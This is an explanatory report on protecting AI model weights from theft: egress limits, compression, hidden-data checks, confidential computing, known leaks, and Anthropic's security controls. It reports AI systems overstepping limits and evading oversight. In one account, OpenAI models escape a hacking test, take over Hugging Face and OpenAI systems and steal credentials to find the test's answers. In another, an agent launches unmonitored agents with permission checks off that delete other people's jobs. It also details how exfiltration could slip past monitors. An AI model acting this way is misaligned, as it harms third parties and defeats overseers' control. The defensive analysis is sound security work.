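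The wait for an equivalent open model may be short. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Open models are also cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if the gap held, anyone could download its equivalent between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps closed models have made since February 2026.

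Real attacks have so far been less inventive than those in the test. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency says AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses they exploit aren't new. A company that fixes known flaws promptly should withstand most of these attacks, but that won't be enough if later attackers have the skills that the Astra models showed.

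Lower costs could also strengthen any effect of publicity. Few people who read about a powerful model can act on the news when an attempt takes a skilled team several months, but many more could if it cost a few hundred dollars.

### How an egress limit works

An egress limit, a cap on outgoing data, works because the weights are much larger than the answers customers need. The company sets the cap high enough to let the answers through but low enough to make copying the weights slow. The cap is much more reliable if a separate device enforces it, because an intruder who controls the servers could turn off a limit set in the servers' own software.

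*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a connection limited to one megabyte a second could serve nearly 3 million people. Copying a two-terabyte model over the same connection would take about 23 days, even if the thief used all of it and no customer got an answer.

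| Data to move | At 1 megabyte a second | At 0.1 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes, uncompressed | 23 days | 231 days |
| 125 gigabytes, after 16-fold compression | 35 hours | 14 days |
| 20 gigabytes, after 100-fold compression | Under 6 hours | 2.3 days |

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft in the meantime, or if the model loses its value. A popular service can't set the limit this low. Sending ten pages a day to a hundred million people would take about 3 terabytes of outgoing text a day, and a connection with that capacity could carry the two-terabyte model in 16 hours. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to compress the answers before they leave, which would allow a lower limit. An egress limit doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

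### How far a thief could compress the weights

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed version has to work immediately and run quickly. A thief can compress the weights further, accept a badly damaged copy, and repair it later with some more training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the file could be made when such repair is possible.

They assume that the attacker has already compromised a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights. Nobody carries anything out of the building. The company inspects outgoing traffic and limits its volume, so the attacker hides pieces of the file in ordinary-looking answers and sends them to accounts it controls. In the model, the number of days this takes is

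T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction that remains after compression, E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. If the company has a fixed probability p of noticing each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes up 3.6 terabytes. They allow the attacker up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of each answer. With both at their upper limits, the formula gives these times:

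| What each user receives | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and half an hour of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Theft is much quicker when the output includes images or speech, because more data can leave that way. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from those that assemble the final output, so that a thief can hide data only in the text.

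The chance of success depends heavily on the assumed rate of detection. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, at which compression raises the chance of completing the text-only theft from about 0.2% to 83%. At 1% a day, the compressed theft would succeed only about 15% of the time. Their analysis favours the thief by keeping the detection rate fixed however active the attacker is, and by ignoring the computing needed to compress a huge file on a server that the company is watching.

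The compression results come from two small models, Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen2-7B (7 billion). The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
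| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The headline claim of 16-fold compression with little loss refers to the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold. Its exam score fell by only 1.6 points, but it became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, giving the correct next token about a third less probability on average. Repairing it took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original model.

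The larger model lost far more, almost half of its advantage over guessing at 11-fold compression. It received repair training on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so the experiment can't show whether more training would have recovered more of that advantage.

The claim of 100-fold compression has the weakest support. Brown and colleagues found that even 160-fold compression changed the individual weights of Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, very little. They lacked the computing power to test whether the compressed model still worked. Their measurements suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would be bad for frontier companies, but small errors in the weights don't prove that a compressed model works.

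The ratios also assume that each weight starts at two bytes. Moonshot AI distributes Kimi K3 in a format that takes only half a byte per weight, so compressing that file to 1.15 bits per weight would make it only about 3.5 times smaller. A company that calculates its egress limit from a file size based on two bytes per weight could badly overestimate how long a theft would take. It would be safer to plan for at least a 16-fold reduction and treat 100-fold as possible but unproven.

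### Defences inside the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three changes to the weights themselves. The first, extra training to make the weights harder to compress, increased the size of the compressed file by only about 3–10%, which is small compared with a 16-fold reduction.

The second defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, was to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker can partly undo this. Brown and colleagues got a rearranged layer working again with a few dozen steps of training, but recovering an entire model was much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down.

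Brown and colleagues were most positive about forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks that record when and where each copy of the weights was made. If a stolen model turned up, the company could find out which server it came from. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A thief who compressed and repaired the model as they did would train it on about 800 times as many tokens as that test used. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it might deter a company or government that fears exposure. It would do little against someone who only runs the model in private.

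### Checking answers for hidden data

Inspecting the model's answers for hidden data can also slow this kind of theft. Simple filters can block long strings of numbers or very odd sentences, but an attacker could hide data in the choice between equally natural words. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether the model would have chosen those words.

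They describe the problem as a game. The attacker controls the server that runs the model and has an accomplice outside. The attacker receives a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and a seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The attacker hides the string in an answer. A checker, called the warden, sees the answer and the seed and decides whether to flag the answer. The attacker wins if the warden lets the answer through and the accomplice reconstructs the string exactly. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and leaves the attacker with almost no better chance of winning than by guessing.

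The warden can do this because honest answers are largely predictable. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then uses a random number to select one. The seed determines that number, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should produce the same answer.

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% and "Lyon" 20%. The server might choose "Paris" for any random number up to 0.7 and "Lyon" for numbers between 0.7 and 0.9. If the seed produces 0.42, an honest server chooses "Paris", and "Lyon" would be suspicious. If the seed produces 0.69999, an honest server could choose either, because the calculated probabilities can vary slightly. Computers round numbers, and chips may add them in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. A dishonest server can therefore hide data only in these borderline cases.

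The check works as follows:

1. The company records every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model. It blocks any answer that has no matching prompt.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the records at random, and the attacker can't predict which.
3. The trusted server runs the same model on the prompt and answer, and estimates how likely an honest server was to choose each token with that seed.
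4. It flags tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold, which the company sets using normal traffic.
5. The security team investigates answers or accounts that look suspicious.

Rinberg and colleagues prove that if the threshold allows τ bits of surprise per token, an answer of ℓ tokens can carry at most ℓ × τ hidden bits without triggering a flag. With a threshold of 0.1 bits per token, for instance, a 1,000-token answer could carry at most 100 hidden bits. A stricter threshold reduces how much can be hidden but produces more false alarms.

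The method was tested on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the abstract gives it as under 1% and the list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. If the rate applies to individual tokens, an honest answer of 1,000 tokens would contain ten false flags on average at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in ten would contain any. At either rate, the company would have to look for patterns across many answers, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest.

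The 200-day figure also assumes that the thief can't compress the file any further. If 16-fold compression worked on that model, the theft would take about 12 days, and 100-fold compression would reduce it to two. A company would need to combine the check with a tight egress limit to make the theft take months again.

Rinberg and colleagues describe the extra computing needed for these checks as minimal. The trusted server can process the whole text of an answer at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it one token at a time. Checking one answer in ten might therefore add roughly 1–3% to the computing needed to generate answers, plus the computing needed to read the prompts again. Checking a sample still works against a large theft. If the company checks 1% of answers, an attacker who hides data in 1,000 answers has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding every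 check.

The method covers only data hidden in a model's answers. It doesn't detect someone who steals a backup, copies the weights through an engineer's laptop or removes a disk. It also leaves out signals in the timing of the answers or the server's power use, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the trusted server or the records. A model that revealed its own weights as part of its normal behaviour would also pass the check, because the trusted copy would do the same.

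### Confidential computing

Both of these papers assume an attacker who can already read the weights. Confidential computing aims to prevent that by keeping the weights encrypted in memory. The chip decrypts them for calculations only inside a protected area, so someone who takes over the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should see only encrypted data.

The company also needs to check, through a process called attestation, that it is sending the weights to a genuine protected chip that runs the right software. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. A separate server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs. It sends the key that decrypts the weights only if both are correct. An intruder who changed the software so that it copied the weights would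 also change the measurement, and so would not get the decryption key.

This protection has failed against attackers with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, including keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, because that protection relies partly on the main processor.

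Confidential computing is therefore most useful against remote intruders, and a company that uses it still needs guarded buildings and trustworthy staff. It also can't protect the weights from a flaw in the approved software, because that software has to read them. An attacker who took control of the software could still try to smuggle the weights out in the model's answers, so egress limits and output checks would remain useful.

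### Dedicated hardware for weights

Some security experts want equipment designed for this purpose. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security were most important. Confidential computing came fourth. A "tamper-proof secure weight module", a specialised device to protect weights against theft and misuse, came eighth. Mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things, such as send out data without permission, came ninth.

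The module would work like the sealed devices that guard cryptographic keys, which use a key when asked but never release it. Many of these devices erase the key if someone tries to open the case. The module would likewise use the weights to answer questions without releasing them. Two years after RAND recommended developing such modules, they were still on the list of things to design and build.

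The same experts put a national strategy to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first, ahead of any technical measure.

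## Known leaks, thefts and break-ins at AI companies

No leading AI company has publicly confirmed that someone stole a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public since. But weights have leaked from Meta and from smaller companies, and intruders and staff have taken other secrets from AI companies.

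The finding also depends on what counts as theft. In 2022, an intruder took image models from NovelAI, a small company, and within days anyone could download them. Most people would call that weight theft, so the finding probably holds only for the leading models.

### Weights that ended up online

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022, three days after it launched the picture generator, someone broke into its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and into other repositories. NovelAI confirmed the next day that proprietary software and source code had leaked. The files spread through the forum 4chan and included the models, which hobbyists were soon running at home. NovelAI had built its picture generator by further training Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so stealing the generator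 gained the thief only the benefit of the extra training.

Meta's LLaMA language models leaked in 2023 without a break-in. Meta announced them on 24 February and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. By 3 March, someone who had received the weights had passed them on, and a download link was on 4chan. It is unclear whether that person was a genuine researcher or had tricked Meta into granting approval. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and continued to give researchers access. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in about three hours.

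A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, and other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral sold only through its API. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak.

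Meta and Mistral had both given model weights to outsiders and relied on a promise not to share them. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells only the model's outputs avoids this risk, unless it also gives copies to cloud providers or large customers.

### Secrets other than weights

The best-documented insider case comes from Google, because prosecutors had to prove in court what the insider took and how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. According to the indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting the material into the notes program on a company laptop and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them. While Ding was in China,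 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was at work there.

Ding was also running a Chinese AI start-up. Google learned in late 2023 that Ding had presented the start-up to investors in Beijing, and only then searched Ding's network activity and found the uploads. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. None of the files contained weights, but the case shows that an employee could take valuable AI secrets for about a year from a company with a large security team. Copying a weights file of several terabytes would have been harder to hide than copying text into a notes program.

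In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) says the intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's products but is not thought to have got any training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. The public found out from the *New York Times* more than a year later.

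Microsoft has run OpenAI's models in its data centres for years. State hackers broke into its email systems twice in 2023. In one of them, which began in May, hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key to forge logins and read US officials' email. The State Department noticed before Microsoft did, and a US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

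In November 2023, a group that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account. The account had no second login check, a precaution that RAND includes even in SL1. The group read the email of senior executives and security staff for about seven weeks before Microsoft noticed, and later used what it learned to access some of Microsoft's source code. No public evidence shows that either group reached any model weights.

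### The breach at Fireworks AI

The closest thing to a new case of weight theft in 2026 is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. It first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. The secrets were things like passwords and access keys.

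David (2026) writes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the attacker "reached" incomplete model weights. It is unclear whether the attacker also copied them, or how much of each model was missing. They were probably customers' own adapted versions of open-weight models, since Fireworks mainly serves those. Even a complete copy of such a model would be worth far less than a frontier company's unreleased model.

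The intruders were probably not looking for weights. Fireworks linked the breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites investigators at Google who had seen LLMjacking cost a victim more than $100,000 in a single day. For a criminal who wants money, this kind of unauthorised access has a clear advantage over weight theft because the victim pays for the chips that run the model. A thief selling access to a stolen model would have to rent those chips.

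The attack on Fireworks affected its customers. David reports that the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving-licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from Cursor's coding agent. Passwords in those records led to a tampered extension for Anthropic's Claude Code that was available from Cursor's servers for about 11 hours. The public statements don't confirm that the same intruder did all of this.

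On 24 October, an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider they had already broken into. A person familiar with the breach told Bloomberg, whose story Claims Journal republished, that it involved tens of thousands of files.

### Other suppliers

Several other incidents in 2026 involved suppliers. Attackers tampered with TanStack, a set of free software components that many programmers use, and the malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had taken intellectual property or got into the systems that serve customers, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list other recent victims, including Lightning AI, which provides tools for building models, and LiteLLM, software that connects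 programs to many different models.

An intruder at Prime Intellect, which also hosts models for customers, replaced a model and left no sign of having taken anything. According to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), for about 53 hours some customers who requested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got answers from a copy altered to remove its refusals. On one set of 100 harmful requests, the original refused 98 and the altered copy refused one. The two did equally well on tests of ability, so customers who judged the model by the quality of its work would have had little reason to suspect the swap.

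This was tampering, not theft, because both versions were already free to download. But an intruder who can replace the weights on a server can probably read them too, so the same access might have been enough to copy a closed model.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in the systems that run its site. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with public models. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. Five days after the disclosure,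 OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers.

OpenAI's technical report in August described a wider intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. None of these accounts lists weights among what the models took.

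The models did much of what a thief would have to do before stealing weights, though that wasn't their aim. They found a zero-day, broke out of a restricted network and took control of machines at two companies that handle valuable models. The systems at Hugging Face were real, and the company's security team detected and stopped the intruder, whereas AISI's later experiment with GPT-6.2 Astra used a simulated network with no defenders.

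### The cases by route

The table sorts the main cases by how the outsider or insider gained access. It leaves out the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, the attacks on DeepSeek's service and the distillation campaigns, because there is no public sign that anyone copied closed weights in these cases.

| Route | Case | What got out | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Google, 2022–23 | Files on AI chips and software | Criminal charges |
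| Approved recipient | Meta, 2023 | LLaMA's weights | Link on 4chan |
| Approved recipient | Mistral, 2024 | An older model's weights | Post on Hugging Face |
| Supplier | OpenAI, 2026 | Nothing important, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's notice |
| Supplier | Uber, Cursor and Notion, 2026 | Personal data, agent records and chats | Companies' notices |
| Outside hacker | NovelAI, 2022 | Source code and weights | Files on 4chan |
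| Outside hacker | OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions | *New York Times* |
| Outside hacker | Microsoft, 2023–24 | Email and source code | Microsoft's notices |
| Outside hacker | Fireworks AI, 2026 | Secrets and datasets, perhaps parts of models | Fireworks' notices |
| AI models under test | Hugging Face, 2026 | Credentials and code | Hugging Face's notice |

In all three known cases where complete weights got out, the public found out because someone posted the weights online. A spy or a rival company would have no reason to do that. We can therefore learn a good deal from the known cases about people who want to share a model, but almost nothing about people who want to keep it to themselves.

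Two of those three leaks came from people with permission to hold the file, and the third came from a small company's code repositories. There is no publicly known attempt to get a frontier model past egress limits or confidential computing. These defences may have discouraged or stopped everyone so far, nobody may have made a serious attempt, or someone may have succeeded without the company finding out.

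Many of the 2026 cases involve suppliers, which fits RAND's view that suppliers are often easier to attack than the companies they serve. But suppliers may be over-represented, because a supplier that loses customers' data usually has to tell those customers, who may then have to tell the public. Uber, for example, filed notices with state attorneys general because the breach exposed drivers' personal data. An AI company that loses only its own weights has no customers to notify.

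The record also gives little evidence for or against the claim that publicity draws attackers, because it rarely shows why an intruder chose a particular company. Where the motive is fairly clear, it was usually something other than a model's fame. The criminals at Fireworks wanted access to sell, and Ding had a start-up that could use Google's designs.

### Why a clean record proves little

Jeffrey Ladish points out that a security team gets almost no feedback on whether it is succeeding. Engineers who build a faster model can measure its speed, but a security team that sees no intruders can't tell whether it kept them all out or failed to detect the most skilled ones. This makes it hard to know whether spending another million dollars on security has achieved anything.

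Victims have failed to notice thefts much less ambitious than stealing a frontier model. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts that contained hidden unique web addresses and traceable login details. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties visited the addresses and used the logins. According to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026), attackers had stolen prompts from three hosting companies, which OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, then dropped. The researchers could detect the theft because the thieves used what they had stolen. Outsiders would have no similar sign of theft if a government ran a stolen model on its own isolated computers.

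Detecting suspicious activity may not be enough to stop it. According to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its models on 27 June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff investigated and decided to let the test continue. A different team had seen some of the same behaviour a month earlier. The models were on OpenAI's own network, and no state was helping them cover their tracks.

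A company's first account of a breach is also often too narrow. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, and Hugging Face's early notice covered much less than OpenAI's later report. Both companies probably reported honestly what they knew at the time. Still, a statement of "no evidence" a few days after a break-in should count for little, especially if the company doesn't say what logs it had or how long it had kept them.

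Companies that discover a theft may keep it to themselves. TheBlaze, citing the *New York Times*, reports that OpenAI's executives didn't announce the 2023 break-in because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and didn't tell the FBI either. Weights contain trade secrets but usually no customer records, so a company could use the same reasoning to keep a weight theft quiet. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

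An intelligence agency that learns of a theft by spying on the thief might keep the theft secret, because announcing it would show the thief how the agency knew. This may be one reason so few of the state attacks known to RAND's experts became public.

How reassuring this silence is therefore depends on the kind of theft. Suppose the initial estimate was a 20% chance that a thief had taken a frontier model's weights. If the thief had a 95% chance of posting them online, the lack of any such post should lower that estimate to about 1%. If the thief was a state and the theft had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two results would remain large for any plausible values. We can be fairly confident that nobody has published the weights of a closed frontier model, but much less confident that no government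 has them.

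## What AI companies do to protect weights, and how outsiders rate them

A company's defences are better evidence of its security than the lack of known thefts, but most public information about those defences comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has published an unusual amount of detail. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes ten controls that protect its weights. Its non-binding plan from October 2024 lists 17 broader measures, and Anthropic said at the time that many were already in place.

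### Limiting who can reach the weights

The simplest measure is to give fewer people and programs access to the weights. This leaves fewer employees who could be bribed to copy them and fewer accounts that an outside hacker could use to steal them. Most researchers need to run or train a model but don't need to open the file that holds it. Anthropic (2026) describes plans for research tools that work without direct access to the weights on the page that tracks its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing severe risks. Employees who need the weights would get access for a limited time and with as few permissions as possible.

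Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve each request for access to the weights, so bribing or deceiving one person is not enough to get them. How much this helps depends on whether the second person really examines the request. Anthropic has seen a similar check fail in its coding agent, where users usually have to review any command that isn't on their approved list before it runs. Anthropic says these reviews seem weak against harmful commands with even simple disguises, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer, which should help reviewers stay attentive.

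Several other controls protect against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. Employees must use a hardware security key as well as a password. The key is a small device that responds only to the real site, so a password captured by a fake login page is useless by itself. An attacker might instead steal a token, the temporary pass that a computer holds after someone has logged in. Anthropic's systems reject operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, and only company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights. The most powerful cloud accounts also require a new login every hour.

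The attacker's remaining option is to work through the employee's own computer, where only approved software can run. That restriction blocks most ordinary malware but does less against a zero-day in an approved program, because the attacker's instructions then run inside software the company trusts. These controls should stop most amateurs and lone professionals and hinder a crime syndicate, but a state with a supply of zero-days could get past several of them.

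### Keeping the file inside

Network segmentation separates systems of different sensitivity, so an intruder in the office network still has to break into the part that holds the weights. An intruder who gets there faces an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave, which Anthropic sets at the network level. Anthropic doesn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. They also can't tell whether separate hardware enforces the cap, as RAND's SL4 requires.

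A related control stops anyone from copying weights to cloud storage outside the company's own accounts. Without it, a thief might copy them to another customer's storage at the same cloud provider, and the data might never cross the connection that the egress limit covers.

Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer, but protecting them while the model runs also requires confidential computing. Neither is among Anthropic's ten controls, but the company calls those ten its "notable" controls, so it may well use others.

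The number of places that hold a model's weights also matters, because a thief needs only one copy. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, and offers other versions on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret government work. Selling a model this way probably puts copies of its weights in several companies' data centres.

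### Staff, suppliers and buildings

Anthropic's 2024 plan for insiders relies mostly on dividing up access. Staff would have different clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, so that one dishonest employee could reach only part of what is valuable. These limits guard against both infiltrators and employees whom someone recruits years after they join. Screening before hiring can catch only the first group, by finding a false identity or a suspicious work history. The company also planned to teach employees about insider risk and encourage them to report concerns.

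The plan for suppliers is to scan outside software before anyone can download it and to require a record of each component's origin and how it was built. Employees' computers come directly from vetted manufacturers. Scans are good at recognising previously reported malicious code, so they should stop criminals who reuse known tools. A state that plants a new backdoor in a trusted supplier's product is more likely to succeed, because the component's record would be genuine.

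The plan for buildings includes searches for hidden listening devices, regular sweeps for intruders and staged break-ins.

### Monitoring, decoys and paid break-ins

Anthropic collects its security logs in one place and uses software to look for unusual patterns. The 2024 plan adds manual checks on who has opened the weights, and decoys that include fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so a single access is a strong warning, even if the intruder is using a real employee's account. But an insider who knows which files are fake can avoid them.

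Companies now also have to monitor their own AI agents, which have some of the same access as human staff. Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, describes one case where this monitoring failed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started further agents with permission checks switched off, and these were also outside the monitoring system. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted many computing jobs belonging to other people.

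Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm it. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computers. Nothing suggests that the agents copied any weights. But the staff might not have noticed an agent that copied files without deleting anything, because it would have caused no disruption.

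Anthropic often checks only a sample of the agent activity it monitors. One automated monitor checks 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. A low rate can still catch behaviour that happens thousands of times, but it would probably miss one short burst of activity, which may be enough to steal login details. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

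Attacks by invited outsiders are among the few direct tests of a company's defences. Anthropic plans to hire outside teams to simulate attacks by dishonest insiders and attacks through suppliers. OpenAI invites outsiders to look for flaws through a bug-hunting programme. In September 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) describes the break-in as part of OpenAI's bug-hunting programme.

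The programme worked in that OpenAI learned of the weakness from people who were trying to help. It is less reassuring that outsiders got so far using a competitor's AI model. But a company may keep its weights and code on separate networks, so access to one doesn't imply access to the other.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic calls its current level of protection AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and said then that it had put more than 100 security controls in place. The aim is to protect weights against most attackers, including cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly excludes three groups:

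- state programmes that target the company specifically, for instance with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider
- roughly ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that can develop attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This group is larger than its name suggests, because it includes the employees best placed to steal a model, regardless of their technical skill. The two-person rule and the egress limit still hinder these employees, but Anthropic doesn't claim that these measures are enough to stop them.

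Until 14 May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them, and called the revision minor. The change did not weaken any control, but it made the standard easier to meet. Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard.

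RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. ASL-3 therefore promises less than SL3, despite the similar name.

According to the August 2026 report, the safeguards still do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new zero-day chains, meaning several unknown flaws exploited one after another. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop such attackers. The report lists the same ten controls as in February. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying which ones. Readers therefore know that at least six controls have limitations, but not how serious they are.

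Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and the abilities of AI models, which attackers can use too, are improving faster than defences. As Anthropic makes its models harder to exploit in other ways, through stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation, people who can no longer get what they want through the API have more reason to steal the weights.

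This last reason could increase attempted thefts without any publicity, so it matters for the claim that publicity draws attackers. Claude Fable 5's launch brought more attention and tighter restrictions at about the same time, because Anthropic's newest defences against distillation applied only to that model when the report's coverage ended in July. A rise in attempted thefts after such a launch could be due to either.

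Some outsiders think ASL-3 is no longer adequate. Anthropic has an unreleased model, which the August report calls Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that protecting it only to ASL-3 is "no good". He still praises Anthropic for disclosing failures it could have kept quiet.

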